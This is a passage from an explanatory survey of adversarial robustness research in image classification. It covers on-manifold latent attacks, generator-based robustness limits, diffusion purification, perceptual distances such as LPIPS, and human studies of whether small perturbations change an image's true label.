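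Training with on-manifold examples reduced the test error, as it should if they are ordinary errors, especially when there were few training images. But the gain shrank as the generator got worse, from large on FONTS to smaller on EMNIST and slight on Fashion-MNIST and CelebA. When Stutz and colleagues replaced the generator on Fashion-MNIST with shifts, rotations and similar transformations, chosen to fool the classifier, the gain returned. Random changes to the latent code did not help.

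*Breaking Latent Prior Bias in Detectors for Generalizable AIGC Image Detection* (2025) found that training a detector of AI-generated images on latent attacks improved its performance on unfamiliar images much more than training on pixel attacks did. A generator is the natural choice for this task because its outputs are one of the two classes. The stand-in therefore matches the set it replaces, at least for that generator.

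The word "essentially" in the generalization claim covers the difference between the test error, which is the share of images that the classifier gets wrong, and the latent attack's measure, which is the share of images that have an error within reach. Suppose each code consists of ten independent standard normal numbers, and the classifier errs on the 1% of codes that lie beyond a flat boundary tilted equally against all ten axes. An attack that can change each number by up to 0.3 can reach an error from about 8% of all images. With a code of 500 numbers, the same limit allows a change of length 6.7, and almost every image has an error within reach, although the test error is still 1%.

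*On the Existence of Consistent Adversarial Attacks in High-Dimensional Linear Classification* (2025) reports the same dependence on the budget. In its model, a linear classifier receives inputs computed from latent variables, and the attack is not allowed to change the true label. The error under attack approaches the ordinary test error only as the budget shrinks to zero, and it approaches 100% as the budget grows. The experiments of Stutz and colleagues are therefore good evidence that the error under on-manifold attack and the test error rise and fall together, but they do not show that a classifier with a low test error will resist on-manifold attacks, because that depends on the budget and on the length of the code.

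Stutz and colleagues also trained one VAE-GAN on all classes together. Since its decoder can turn a 3 into an 8, they lowered the limit on each entry of the latent perturbation from 0.3 to 0.1, which shrinks the searched region by a factor of 3^10, or about 59,000. Even so, some attacks changed the true class of the image. Training on these examples no longer reduced test error, which was slightly higher than after ordinary training on FONTS and EMNIST.

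The success rate of the latent attack still followed the test error, which Stutz and colleagues take as a sign that their claim extends to less strict definitions. But if a success rate that includes wrongly labelled images also follows the test error, then following it is weak evidence that the examples are valid.

### A dataset drawn by a generator

Training on a generator's images and testing on real photographs mixes the effect of the attack with that of the mismatch between the two sets. In *Dual Manifold Adversarial Robustness*, Lin, Lau and colleagues (2020) removed the mismatch by building a dataset entirely from a generator's outputs. They chose 69,480 training and 7,200 test photographs from ten broad ImageNet categories and trained a StyleGAN on the training photographs. StyleGAN converts a random code into a second, "style" code and generates an image from that. For each photograph,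 they searched for the style code whose image came closest, using a combination of the L1 norm and a perceptual distance, and put that image in the dataset instead of the photograph.

They then trained classifiers on these pictures, some on pixel attacks of up to 4/255 per value, some on changes of up to 0.02 in each entry of the style code, and some on both. The table gives the accuracy on test pictures.

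| Training | No attack | Pixel attack | Latent attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 74.7% | 0.0% | 0.3% |
| On pixel attacks | 73.3% | 38.9% | 7.2% |
| On latent attacks | 78.1% | 0.3% | 27.5% |
| On both | 78.0% | 37.9% | 20.5% |

Training on one kind of attack gave little protection against the other. Training on latent attacks raised accuracy on unaltered pictures, as Stutz and colleagues also found, and using a weaker latent attack raised it further, to 80.8%. Training on both kinds also improved robustness to attacks not used in training, such as artificial fog. Lin and colleagues report similar improvements on the original photographs.

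The first row fits poorly with the idea that on-manifold robustness is generalization. The ordinary classifier was right on three quarters of the unaltered pictures, yet the latent attack found an error near almost all of them. Either most correctly classified pictures have errors close by, which ordinary test error cannot reveal, or the attack changed what some pictures show. A single StyleGAN generates all ten classes, so the small perturbation limit of 0.02 is the only safeguard against the attack changing a picture's class.

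### Why latent attacks look weak in one study and strong in another

*Understanding Adversarial Robustness Against On-manifold Adversarial Examples* (Xiao, Yang and colleagues, 2022) reports that on-manifold attacks succeed more often than off-manifold ones, which seems to contradict Stutz and colleagues. The study uses two stand-ins for the image set. One is a conditional generator, which takes the class as an extra input, so that the label should stay the same while the code changes. The other is the plane spanned by the leading eigenvectors of the training images of one class, which are the directions in which those images vary most.

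The table gives the accuracy under the strongest pixel and latent attacks in the study, so a lower figure means a stronger attack.

| Training | MNIST, pixel | MNIST, latent | CIFAR-10, pixel | CIFAR-10, latent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 3.9% | 10.7% | 5.4% | 3.4% |
| On pixel attacks | 95.5% | 15.5% | 50.2% | 8.5% |
| On latent attacks | 2.1% | 96.8% | 3.2% | 26.7% |
| On both | 95.7% | 96.0% | 49.8% | 28.5% |

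(The study also reports ImageNet results, but they match those of Lin and colleagues in 15 of 16 entries, so they are not independent evidence.)

On ordinarily trained classifiers, the two attacks are about equally strong. The latent attack is slightly stronger on CIFAR-10 and weaker on MNIST. The MNIST result agrees with that of Stutz and colleagues, whose handwritten characters MNIST resembles most. The latent attack has a large advantage only against classifiers trained on pixel attacks, and the pixel attack is stronger against those trained on latent attacks. To explain this pattern, Xiao and colleagues analyse mixtures of normal distributions, for which the true set is known. They prove that adversarial training in this setting acts mainly in off-manifold directions and does little in on-manifold ones.

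Xiao and colleagues also used a larger latent budget on MNIST, letting each entry of the code change by up to 1, where Stutz and colleagues allowed 0.3. Xiao and colleagues chose their budgets by the quality of the generated pictures and acknowledge that the pictures can be far from the originals. On MNIST, the classifier trained on pixel attacks withstood changes of up to 0.3 per pixel on 95.5% of the images, but withstood the latent attack on only 15.5%. For at least 80% of the images, then, the latent attack either changed some pixel by more than 0.3, which is much more likely, or found an error that the pixel attack had missed.

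A latent attack cannot succeed more often than a perfect pixel attack with the same pixel budget, because the images a generator can produce within a given pixel distance of x are a subset of all images within that distance. If latent attacks succeed more often in a study, then either they were allowed larger pixel changes or the pixel attack was imperfect. Large latent changes can still be legitimate, since a moved disc is still a disc, but a comparison of success rates depends on the budget given to each attack.

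The eigenvector experiment avoids this problem because both kinds of attack have the same L2 limit and number of directions. On CIFAR-10, attacks confined to the 500 leading eigenvectors cut an ordinarily trained classifier's accuracy to 12%, compared with 22% for the last 500 and 5% for an unrestricted attack. This supports Xiao and colleagues, although the difference is modest. For a classifier trained on pixel attacks, they report accuracies of 59% and 66% with 1,000 directions, but they don't make clear which figure belongs to the leading eigenvectors.

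The plane is also a crude stand-in for the image set. It has 500 dimensions, about 20 times the neighbour-based estimate for CIFAR-10, and moving along it in a straight line soon leaves the image set if that set is curved. The leading directions of variation among photographs are mostly broad patches of light and colour, so the experiment shows that classifiers are more sensitive to smooth changes than to fine ones. It does not show whether smooth changes leave a photograph natural.

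### Generators and the best achievable robustness

A generator can also be used to derive a limit on the robustness of any classifier, as Alhussein Fawzi and colleagues showed in 2018. The first step of their argument is that if a generator produces all classes from codes drawn from one normal distribution, every classifier has to divide the code space, and many codes lie close to a boundary. With two equally common classes, at least 68% of the codes lie within distance 1 of the boundary, wherever the classifier places it.

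The second step converts distances between codes into distances between pictures. Let L be the generator's sensitivity, the largest ratio of the pixel change to the code change that causes it. A code change of length ε/L then moves the picture by at most ε. In the two-class example, an attacker who can move each picture by a pixel distance of up to L can therefore change the classifier's answer on at least 68% of the pictures.

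Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2020), in *Understanding the Intrinsic Robustness of Image Distributions using Conditional Generative Models*, found that this limit is uninformative in practice. They trained a GAN on all MNIST digits, and its sensitivity was about 27 because a single generator has to change the picture quickly between one digit and the next. With this value, the published formula gives an upper limit on robust accuracy of more than 100% for any L2 distance below 3. For small perturbations, this formula is looser than the two-class calculation.

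They therefore used conditional generators, which draw each class from its own code space. Classes no longer share a dividing surface, so the new limit depends on the errors that a classifier makes without any attack. If it errs on a share α of a class, then the share of images with an error within pixel distance ε is at least

Φ(Φ⁻¹(α) + ε/L)

where Φ(t) is the probability that a standard normal number is below t, and Φ⁻¹ is its inverse. The inequality holds because a set of given probability under a normal distribution gains the least when it expands by a fixed distance if it is everything on one side of a flat boundary. For α = 5% and ε/L = 1, the formula gives 26%, so no such classifier can be right on more than 74% of the images under attack.

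Zhang and colleagues estimated L for each class by sampling 1,000 codes with 2,000 neighbours each and recording the largest ratios. They then trained classifiers on images from the generators and compared the best robust accuracy with the limit. "ImageNet10" consists of images of ten ImageNet classes, generated by BigGAN and shrunk to 32 by 32 pixels.

| L2 distance | MNIST, best achieved | MNIST, limit | ImageNet10, best achieved | ImageNet10, limit |
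|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 94.8% | 98.2% | 68.5% | 83.5% |
| 2.0 | 83.5% | 97.8% | 49.1% | 81.8% |
| 3.0 | 58.9% | 97.2% | 27.8% | 80.0% |

The limits barely fall as the distance grows. For ImageNet10, the assumed error without attack is 15%, so the limit starts at 85%. A distance of 2.0 corresponds to a code change of only about 0.13. The estimate of L is probably too small because it uses random neighbours, few of which lie in the most sensitive direction. A larger L would bring the limit even closer to 85%.

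A gap of 33 percentage points at a distance of 2.0 could mean that training methods are poor or that the limit is far too high. To help decide between these, Zhang and colleagues searched for errors among the generator's own pictures within the allowed pixel distance. Classifiers were much more robust to this search than to ordinary pixel attacks, and on ImageNet10 they came close to the limit. A classifier could in principle make the same errors on generated pictures and none elsewhere, so the best achievable robustness is at least as high as the robustness on generated pictures. The argument is good, but the search depends heavily on where it starts, and any errors it misses make the estimated robustness too high.

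The result is compatible with the off-manifold explanation, since most errors near generated pictures are images the generator can't produce. As with the planes from an autoencoder, part of the difference comes from dimension alone. BigGAN's latent code has 120 dimensions, and confining an attack on a linear classifier to a random 120-dimensional plane makes it go about five times as far to cause an error.

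Zhang and colleagues conclude that the claim of inevitable adversarial examples does not apply to real image distributions. Their evidence supports the narrower conclusion that, for images from these generators, this particular argument leaves a lot of room for more robust classifiers. It provides little information about photographs that the generators do not reproduce.

### Purification with diffusion models

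Defenders use generators too. Early methods searched a GAN's or VAE's codes for the picture nearest to the received image and classified that picture instead. Most methods have used diffusion models since 2022, when Weili Nie and colleagues introduced the idea. This defence, known as purification, adds Gaussian noise to the received image, runs the diffusion model to remove the noise and classifies the result. *FlowPure* (2025) describes the aim as projecting adversarial examples onto the learned distribution of clean images, and *NAPPure* (2025) describes it as returning images to the data manifold after they have deviated from it.

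The usual justification is a theorem by Nie and colleagues. It states that adding more noise, in equal amounts, to natural and adversarial images steadily reduces the Kullback-Leibler divergence between their distributions, a measure of how easily one can tell the two apart. *Towards more transferable adversarial attack in black-box manner* (2025) suggests that this is why purification works.

At realistic noise levels, though, the noise does not hide the attack. An attack that changes every value of a CIFAR-10 image by 8/255 has an L2 length of 1.7. Noise with a standard deviation of 0.25 per value already obscures much of the picture, but its standard deviation along the direction of the attack is also 0.25, about a seventh of the attack's length. Removing the attack therefore depends mostly on the denoising step.

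That step removes more of a change in some directions than in others. For normally distributed data, the fraction of a change that a denoiser keeps in a given direction equals that direction's contribution to the effective dimension. Purification is thus a soft projection that removes changes in directions where natural images hardly vary at that scale and lets the rest through. An on-manifold attack should mostly survive it, which fits the claim in *Gradient-Free Adversarial Purification with Diffusion Models* (2025) that existing methods work poorly against unrestricted adversarial examples, whose changes need not stay inside an Lp ball.

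A true projection would also return the nearest natural image. Purification instead draws one of the many clean images that could have led to the noisy one. The original and the purified image are two such candidates, equally far on average from their mean, so the expected squared distance between them is

2 × s² × (effective dimension at noise level s)

Purification changes an image even without an attack. At s = 0.25, if CIFAR-10 images have an effective dimension above 24 at this scale, the purified image ends up farther from the original than the attacked image was. *Demystifying Adversarial Robustness in Diffusion Models* (2025) notes that a common way of testing these defences assumes that purification brings adversarial images close to clean ones.

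Distance matters because, as *NADD* (2026) points out, the theorem does not guarantee that the purified image belongs to the same class as the original. Adding more noise removes more of the attack but also more of the detail that distinguishes similar classes. *Diffusion or Non-Diffusion Adversarial Defenses* (2025) analyses the accuracy that classifiers lose on clean images first processed by a diffusion model, and argues that a purifier should also preserve the correct classification of ordinary photographs outside its training data.

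The benefit of purification is also hard to measure. Purification draws fresh noise for every image, which makes gradients unreliable, and its long chain of denoising steps means they require a lot of compute. *Robust Evaluation of Diffusion-Based Adversarial Purification* (2023) re-examined existing tests and recommended a more reliable procedure, but *FlowPure* still describes the robustness of diffusion-based purification as frequently overestimated. DiffHammer, a strong recent attack, searches for the random denoising paths on which the defence fails. A successful attack of this kind doesn't show whether the diffusion model failed to return the image to the set or the classifier erred on a natural-looking image.

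By 2026, some researchers were using diffusion models to train classifiers rather than to defend them at test time. Huang, Chen and Lin (2026), in *Expanding the Role of Diffusion Models for Robust Classifier Training*, build on a method that adds up to 50 million generated images to adversarial training on CIFAR-10. They also train the classifier's internal activations to resemble those of a diffusion model, which improved accuracy with and without attacks on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet. They describe purification as computationally demanding and vulnerable to attackers who know about it. RobustBench, a widely used ranking of defences, excludes methods that rely on randomness at test time.

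A generative model can approximate the image set less closely when it supplies training images than when it is used for attacks, because an unrealistic picture among millions does little harm to training. In an attack, a single misclassified unrealistic picture is wrongly counted as an on-manifold error.

In *Diffusion Models are Robust Pretrainers*, Yagoda, Abu-Hussein and Giryes (2025) trained small classifiers on the activations of a frozen diffusion model, without adversarial training. One of them reached 73% accuracy on clean CIFAR-10 images and 56% under AutoAttack, a standard set of strong attacks. The same classifier scored only 44% under one of the attacks in AutoAttack, so the full set should have brought accuracy at least that low if it had worked properly. The random noise used in computing the activations probably made the attacks fail. Huang, Chen and Lin report that accuracy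 drops substantially when the attacker averages over this noise.

### How errors in the stand-in bias the results

The designer chooses the length of the generator's code, which sets the dimension of the stand-in. *Latent Geometric Chords for Query-Efficient Decision-Based Adversarial Attacks* (2026) notes that a latent attack searches at most as many dimensions as the code has numbers. If the code is too short, the attack never tries some natural variations, so the classifier looks more robust on the manifold than it is, and errors in the missing directions count as off-manifold. For example, if a generator of discs always draws radius 4, an attack that uses it would miss a classifier's error of calling every disc of radius 4.9 "large". Stutz and colleagues used ten numbers per class for handwritten characters, while estimates of the dimension of the MNIST digits range from 7 to 152.

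A code that is too long makes the classifier look less robust, because the attack can reach unnatural pictures and errors on them count against the classifier. *Latent Transfer Attack* (2026) searches the codes of the autoencoder inside a pretrained diffusion system. These codes can have thousands of numbers, and most do not decode to anything like a photograph, which is why the system needs a diffusion model to choose them. *Latent Geometric Chords* doubles the number of searchable dimensions by adding the difference between two generated pictures to the original image. For the discs, this usually adds one bright and one dark disc to a third, so the result leaves the image set.

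A continuous generator has connected outputs, so a single generator for all digits also draws shapes between a 3 and an 8. Attacks move towards these shapes because the classifier changes its answer there. Counting them as errors makes on-manifold robustness look too low, and training on them with the original label teaches the classifier mistakes. A separate generator for each class avoids shapes between classes, but it may still draw shapes between distinct forms within a class, such as the two printed forms of the letter a. Gaps make upper limits on robustness like that of Fawzi and colleagues too high, because a generator that crosses a gap quickly must be highly sensitive to its input, and this sensitivity raises the limit until it rules out nothing.

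Real images that the generator can't produce cause two errors. The attack cannot find the classifier's mistakes on them, so robustness looks too high. Encoding and decoding such an image also changes it before any attack begins, so the classifier may already be wrong, which makes robustness look too low. Reporting accuracy on unattacked reconstructions, as in the dataset of Lin and colleagues, separates this second error from the effect of the attack. Purification may turn a rare but genuine photograph into a more common one, so that the classifier appears to fail on a clean image.

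The generator also produces unnatural images, with smeared textures or broken outlines. When a classifier errs on one of these, the error counts as on-manifold. This overstates how much of the classifier's weakness lies on natural images and understates the share that the off-manifold explanation could account for. Asking people to judge the images, as *SCOOTER* (2025) does for three diffusion-based attacks, can catch some of these cases.

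Equal steps in the code can produce unequal changes in the picture. Zhang and colleagues estimated a sensitivity of 7.8 for the digit 3 and 10.3 for the digit 4, so the same limit on code changes can allow a 4 to change about a third more than a 3. A classifier that handles both digits equally well will then look less robust on 4s. This can happen even with a perfect generator. Shifting a disc of radius 4 by one pixel changes the image by 2.0 in L2 distance, while the same shift changes a disc of radius 9 by 3.0. Zhang and colleagues also apply the highest sensitivity of any class to all ten, which makes their upper limit on robustness too high. Attacks can avoid depending on the code's scale by limiting pixel distance instead, as Zhang and colleagues did when they searched the generator's own pictures for errors.

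## Pixel distance, perceptual distance and unchanged labels

An attack that limits pixel distance, whether it searches pixels or latent codes, assumes that a small change to the numbers is also a small change to a viewer and leaves the class alone. Papers that describe an altered image as staying on the manifold usually rely on the same assumption, but they use the phrase for three properties that need not occur together:

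- The altered image lies at a small pixel distance from the image set.
- It looks natural to people.
- It keeps its true label.

### A shift, some speckle and a larger disc

If someone moves a photograph one pixel to the right, hardly anyone who sees the two versions separately could tell them apart. Both are natural images with the same label, but the pixel distance between them can be large. Leaving aside the column at the edge, it equals √D times the typical (root-mean-square) difference between horizontally neighbouring values. The longest change within the usual limit of 8/255 is √D times 8/255, or 1.74 for a 32 by 32 colour image, so the shift is longer whenever neighbouring values differ by more than eight grey levels. This is probably true of most photographs of this size, in which a whole horse or truck takes up about 30 pixels. For a disc of radius 4 and grey value 0.5, drawn in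 all three colour channels, the shift has a length of about 2.7. (The earlier figure of 2.0 was for a single channel and ignored the averaging within pixels, which lowers it to 1.6.)

Adding faint speckle to the disc image, by randomly changing each value by up to 8/255, moves it by at most 1.74, less than the shift does, but takes it out of the image set. The label stays the same. A viewer who looks closely may notice the speckle against the plain background, but nobody would notice it on a photograph of gravel.

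A step in a generator's latent code can change the label while the picture stays natural, as when the disc of radius four grew to radius six and became "large". Stutz and colleagues illustrate the same problem with handwritten characters, where a step along the image set can turn a 5 into an image that is more likely a 6 than a 5.

### A definition that nobody can check

The label invariance that Stutz and colleagues require of on-manifold adversarial examples is meant to exclude such cases. In symbols, an altered image x̃ keeps the label y if

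p(y | x̃) > p(y′ | x̃) for every other class y′

Here p is the true distribution of images and labels. If 5s and 6s are equally common and a certain smudged shape turns up three times as often among the 5s, the shape has a 75% probability of being a 5, so its true label is 5. A probability of 51% would also be enough, so the definition gives a definite label even to shapes that people find ambiguous.

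Checking the inequality requires the true distribution. A researcher who could check it for every image could always pick the most probable class, which is the best possible classifier, and would not need f. Estimated densities are a poor substitute. The estimates from Guth and colleagues' two density networks typically differed by a factor of about 10^41, and an error that large could easily reverse a comparison between two classes unless the errors for both classes happened to cancel.

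The definition also doesn't cover ordinary adversarial examples. Stutz and colleagues argue that these have zero probability under the data distribution, which would make the probability of each class given the image zero divided by zero, and so undefined. An image of a 5 with added speckles keeps its label only because people still judge it to be a 5.

Still, the definition matters for some arguments about robustness. Dimitris Tsipras and colleagues used a toy problem to argue that no classifier can be both robust and accurate. Stutz and colleagues object that the attacker in that problem may change the true label, so its successful attacks are not adversarial examples.

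*Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations* (Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues, 2020) replaces the true distribution with a labelling oracle, in practice a group of people. The oracle assigns every possible input either a class or no class, so it also covers images that people can label but that never occur in the data. The disadvantage is that people have to judge each image.

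Tramèr and colleagues call a distance aligned with the oracle if any two images of the same class are closer together than any two images of different classes. They prove that constructing such a distance is as hard as solving the classification task. Given an aligned distance, one could keep a single labelled image of each class and classify any new image by giving it the label of the closest one.

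Researchers may not need the ideal distance that the lemma rules out. To test a classifier, they only need a distance and an ε such that no image within ε of the original belongs to another class. Even the L2 norm works if ε is small enough. But the largest safe ε differs from image to image, and finding it also requires the oracle.

### Comparing images by a network's features

Perceptual distances aim for something more modest, a number that tracks how different two images look. The most widely used one in this field is LPIPS (Learned Perceptual Image Patch Similarity), which Richard Zhang and colleagues introduced in 2018. It works as follows:

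1. Run both images through a trained image network and record the activations at several layers. Each layer has a grid of positions, with one number per channel at each position.
2. At each position, divide the list of channel values by its length, so that every list has length 1.
3. Multiply each channel by a weight, learned from people's judgements of which images look alike.
4. Subtract one image's values from the other's, square the differences, sum over channels, average over the positions in each layer and add up the layers.

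Suppose a layer has two channels, with values (3, 4) at some position in the first image and (6, 8) in the second. LPIPS scales each pair to unit length, so both become (0.6, 0.8) and the difference is zero. The result depends only on the relative sizes of the channel values. If the second image had (4, 3) instead, its pair would become (0.8, 0.6), and the squared differences would add up to 0.08.

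In *Perceptual Adversarial Robustness*, Laidlaw, Singla and Feizi (2020) used this distance to define a threat model, a rule for which changes an attacker may make. They leave out the learned weights and take the square root of the total. The attacker may change an image in any way that keeps its LPIPS distance from the original below a limit, 0.5 on CIFAR-10. If five layers all differed as much as in the example above, the distance would be 0.63.

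Finding such changes is harder than in an Lp ball because the limit itself depends on a network. Their strongest method, the Lagrangian Perceptual Attack (LPA), maximises the margin by which a wrong class outscores the right one, minus a penalty

λ × max(0, d − ε)

where d is the LPIPS distance from the original. The penalty is zero inside the limit, and the attack adjusts λ until it finds an error there.

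To check LPIPS against human vision, Laidlaw and colleagues showed online participants pairs of images. Each image appeared for one second, with a blank screen for a quarter of a second between them, and participants said whether the two were the same. Most pairs consisted of a photograph and a version of it altered by one of seven attacks at one of three strengths. Participants made about 14,000 judgements of 2,800 pairs. They called 4.1% of identical pairs different, so careless answers were rare.

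The share of "different" answers correlated at 0.94 with the LPIPS distance computed from AlexNet, a 2012 image classifier. The correlation is between averages for groups of images, one for each attack and strength, so it is weaker evidence about single images. Even an untrained network matched the answers better than the L2 norm did, which suggests that part of the benefit comes from comparing local patterns rather than from anything the network learned about objects.

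### Robustness to attacks outside the training set

Laidlaw and colleagues then trained classifiers on images from a faster version of their attack. The table gives accuracies on ImageNet-100, a 100-class subset of ImageNet. The spatial attack bends the image slightly, the recolouring attack shifts its colours, and the JPEG attack changes its JPEG coefficients. "All five" is the share of images the classifier got right under every one of the five attacks above it.

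| Attack | Ordinary training | Trained on L∞ attacks | Trained on L2 attacks | Trained on perceptual attacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 89.1% | 81.7% | 75.3% | 72.6% |
| L∞ | 0.0% | 55.7% | 46.1% | 45.0% |
| L2 | 0.0% | 3.7% | 41.0% | 37.7% |
| JPEG | 0.0% | 10.8% | 56.6% | 53.0% |
| Spatial | 0.0% | 4.6% | 22.8% | 51.3% |
| Recolouring | 2.4% | 37.5% | 31.2% | 45.1% |
| All five | 0.0% | 0.5% | 12.3% | 32.5% |
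| LPA | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.5% | 2.4% |

Perceptual training used none of the five attacks, but the resulting network classified more than twice as many images correctly under every one of them as the next best method. The gain comes from the spatial and recolouring attacks. Training on L2 attacks did slightly better on the other three. On CIFAR-10, the best perceptually trained network classified 27.8% of images correctly under all four attacks, compared with 21.4% for a network trained on those four. Its accuracy without an attack was lower, at 71.6% compared with 84.0%.

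Laidlaw and colleagues explain the result by comparing distances. Attacks that are about equally visible have similar LPIPS distances but very different Lp distances, so an Lp ball large enough to include slightly warped images would also include images ruined by noise.

The last row is less encouraging because LPA reduced even the perceptually trained network's accuracy to 2.4%. Laidlaw and colleagues describe these attacks as imperceptible, which would make the errors genuine. If some of the images look different to people, this is less clear, because the researchers asked participants only whether two images were the same, not what the images showed.

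### Fooling the distance

LPIPS may be a poor measure of visible change because it is computed by an image network, and such networks have adversarial examples. A pattern too faint to see might change AlexNet's features a lot, so the threat model would exclude an image that it should allow. A clearly visible change might also barely move the features, so the threat model would allow an image that no longer looks like the original.

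Markus Kettunen, Erik Härkönen and Jaakko Lehtinen showed in *E-LPIPS* (2019) that attacks can make LPIPS sharply contradict human judgement. They made it harder to attack by averaging the distance over many random transformations of the two images. Sara Ghazanfari and colleagues proposed two other remedies in 2023. *R-LPIPS* uses features from adversarial training, and *LipSim* uses a network whose output can't change faster than its input, which gives a guarantee for every L2 change up to some size.

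These two remedies bring back the problem that perceptual distances were supposed to solve. Hardening a distance requires choosing which changes it should ignore, and both papers use small Lp changes. A distance hardened this way may resist faint speckle but still misjudge a bent or recoloured image.

When a classifier's own features define the distance, as they did for the perceptually trained network in the table, the distance changes during training. Training could then, in principle, make the task easier by making the classifier more sensitive to certain image changes, which would put those changes outside the limit. Laidlaw and colleagues avoided this problem in their tests by measuring distance with a separate AlexNet.

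Researchers still use LPIPS as a substitute for how visible a change is to people. *How Much Do ℓ1 Attacks Need Concentrated Perturbations?* (2026) limits how much an attack can change any one pixel and finds that this brings the attacked images closer to the originals under LPIPS and a similar measure. The paper notes that these measurements do not directly show that people would find the changes harder to detect.

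### Do people notice the change?

Whether people notice a perturbation is a separate question from whether they see a different object, and studies have tested both. In *Pushing the Frontier of Black-Box LVLM Attacks via Fine-Grained Detail Targeting* (2026), which attacks models that relate images to text, participants sorted 50 images, half of them attacked, into "perturbed" and "clean". They flagged 42% of the attacked images at a perturbation limit of 16/255 and 27.4% at 8/255. The drop alone does not measure the change in visibility, because participants also wrongly flagged more clean images at the lower limit.

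In a second test in the same paper, ten participants saw 40 images, ten from each of four attacks with the same L∞ limit of 16/255, and picked the 20 that looked most perturbed. They picked 84% of the images from one attack, 54% from another and about 30% from each of the remaining two. Because participants had to pick half of the images, these percentages only rank the attacks. Still, changes within the same L∞ limit can clearly differ a great deal in visibility.

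Not all researchers consider a perturbation of 8/255 invisible. *Salient Information Preserving Adversarial Training Improves Clean and Robust Accuracy* (2025) describes a survey of 330 people on bird photographs of 224 by 224 pixels. To teach participants what to look for, the survey uses an image perturbed by 8/255 as its example of a "highly perturbed" image.

### Small changes that turn one digit into another

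Tramèr and colleagues looked for small changes that alter the true label while the classifier's answer stays the same. They call the results invariance adversarial examples, since the classifier ignores a change that it should respond to. (The related case of large changes that leave a model's answer the same is the subject of *A New Kind of Adversarial Example* (2026).)

Their automatic method takes an MNIST digit, searches the training images of other classes, rotates and shifts each of them slightly and picks the one that comes closest to the original. It then makes the original more like that image, within the limit. One of the researchers also altered 50 digits by hand in an image editor that enforced the limit. Forty people each classified 100 digits, half unaltered. A change counted as successful if at least 70% of the people who saw the image agreed on a label other than the original.

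| Change | Images with a new label |
|---|---|
| None | 0% |
| A few pixels (26 on average when successful), automatic | 55% |
| Up to 0.3 per pixel, automatic | 21% |
| Up to 0.3 per pixel, by hand | 26% |
| Up to 0.4 per pixel, automatic | 37% |
| Up to 0.4 per pixel, by hand | 88% |

Limits of 0.3 and 0.4 per pixel are standard for MNIST, and researchers had reported robust classifiers at both. One defence came with a proof that at least 87% of its answers on test images stay correct under any change of up to 0.4 per pixel. On the 100 automatically altered digits, its answers matched the original labels 96% of the time but people's new labels only 63% of the time. On the digits altered by hand, they matched people's labels 12% of the time. The proof is correct, but it guarantees only that the classifier's answer stays the same, and for many of these images that answer is no longer right.

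Robust training made networks agree with people less often. On the successful changes of up to 0.3, an undefended network agreed with people 33% of the time, and a network trained on attacks of that size never did. The number of images is small, but the trend held across networks trained with different limits, and even networks trained with limits below 0.1 did worse on these images than the undefended network.

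MNIST is an extreme case because its digits are nearly black and white and the limits are large. At a limit of 0.5, an attacker could turn every digit into the same uniform grey. Tramèr and colleagues use two ImageNet examples to suggest that the problem is more general. Replacing a goldfinch with a pineapple took a change of L2 length 19, and replacing a hermit crab with a strawberry took 22. Random noise of the same lengths was hardly visible. Any photograph in which the object is small allows a similar replacement.

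### Photographs that people see as something else

Gaziv, Lee and DiCarlo (2023), in *Robustified ANNs Reveal Wormholes Between Human Category Percepts*, altered ImageNet photographs of 224 by 224 pixels using attacks on an ordinary ResNet-50 and on adversarially trained ResNet-50s. The 119 online participants saw images for 200 milliseconds each and chose one of nine categories, such as "dog", "bird" or "crab".

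The changes had an L2 length of at most 30. Random noise of that length does not affect what people see, and two ImageNet photographs are typically about 130 apart. Changes made by attacking the ordinary network had almost no effect on people, but when a robust network was attacked, about 90% of people's answers at a length of 30 no longer named the original category. When the attack aimed at a particular category, people chose it 60% of the time, against 11% for random guessing. Mixing in a real photograph of the target category within the same limit had no effect.

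Short viewing times could explain some errors, but results were similar for times between 100 and 800 milliseconds. Changes also had to be about twice as large to mislead people as often as they misled the robust networks.

A length of 30 is well above what most robustness studies allow. For an image of this size, the longest change within 8/255 has a length of 12.2, and the longest within 4/255, the usual limit on ImageNet, has a length of 6.1. With the most effective attack, 10% of answers named the target category only when the length reached about 9. The study therefore provides little evidence that changes within 4/255 affect what people see, though changes within 8/255 may do so for some images.

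Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024) tested the usual CIFAR-10 perturbation limit of 8/255 in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*. Their most robust network, the best at the time, correctly classified 73.71% of the 10,000 test images under AutoAttack at this limit. Three members of the research team and GPT-4 then classified the 2,629 attacked images that the network got wrong. Afterwards, the three people classified the same images without the attack.

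The participants' average accuracy was 25% lower on the attacked images than on the originals, and each participant's accuracy fell by at least 21%. If they had got all the other attacked images right, their average over the whole test set would be 90.46%, which implies that they were right on only about 64% of the 2,629 images, compared with 44% for GPT-4.

Bartoldson and colleagues counted an attacked image as valid if at least two of the four people labelled it correctly, or if one did so with high confidence. This rule made 727 images invalid. In 39% of these, the network and most of the people gave the same wrong answer, so the attack had apparently produced a recognisable object of another class. The rest no longer showed any clear object.

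The panel consisted of only three researchers, who knew what the study was about. The 90% estimate also covers only images from an attack on one network. The same paper extrapolated from many training runs and predicted that robust accuracy would level off near 90% regardless of computing power. The agreement with the human figure is striking but could be a coincidence.

### Later studies

Fort (2025), in *A Note on Implementation Errors in Recent Adaptive Attacks Against Multi-Resolution Self-Ensembles*, describes two CIFAR-100 images that an attack altered by at most 8/255. The attack made a defended classifier mistake a house for a road and the sea for a mountain, and a lecture audience choosing from a short list of classes mostly made the same mistakes. This evidence is anecdotal because the two images were selected and the list was short, but it agrees with the CIFAR-10 results. The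 note is mainly about a bug in an earlier attack on the same defence. That attack started each round from the already altered image, so the total change grew to as much as 160/255 even though each round stayed within 8/255.

In *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization*, Reznik, Sipper and colleagues (2026) tested whether robust classifiers classify images as people do. They took pairs from four robust ImageNet classifiers and searched the inputs of BigGAN for pictures that the two classifiers confidently assigned to different classes. For each of the 1,008 resulting pictures, ten of 60 participants chose between those two classes.

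On pictures designed to make two classifiers disagree, each of the four classifiers agreed with individual participants between 48.6% and 51.3% of the time, while the majority of the other participants agreed with the individual between 85.0% and 86.8% of the time. The classifiers' average had to be about 50%, because the two classifiers always disagreed on such a picture and the participant had to pick one of their answers. In this experiment, none of the four was clearly closer to people than the others.

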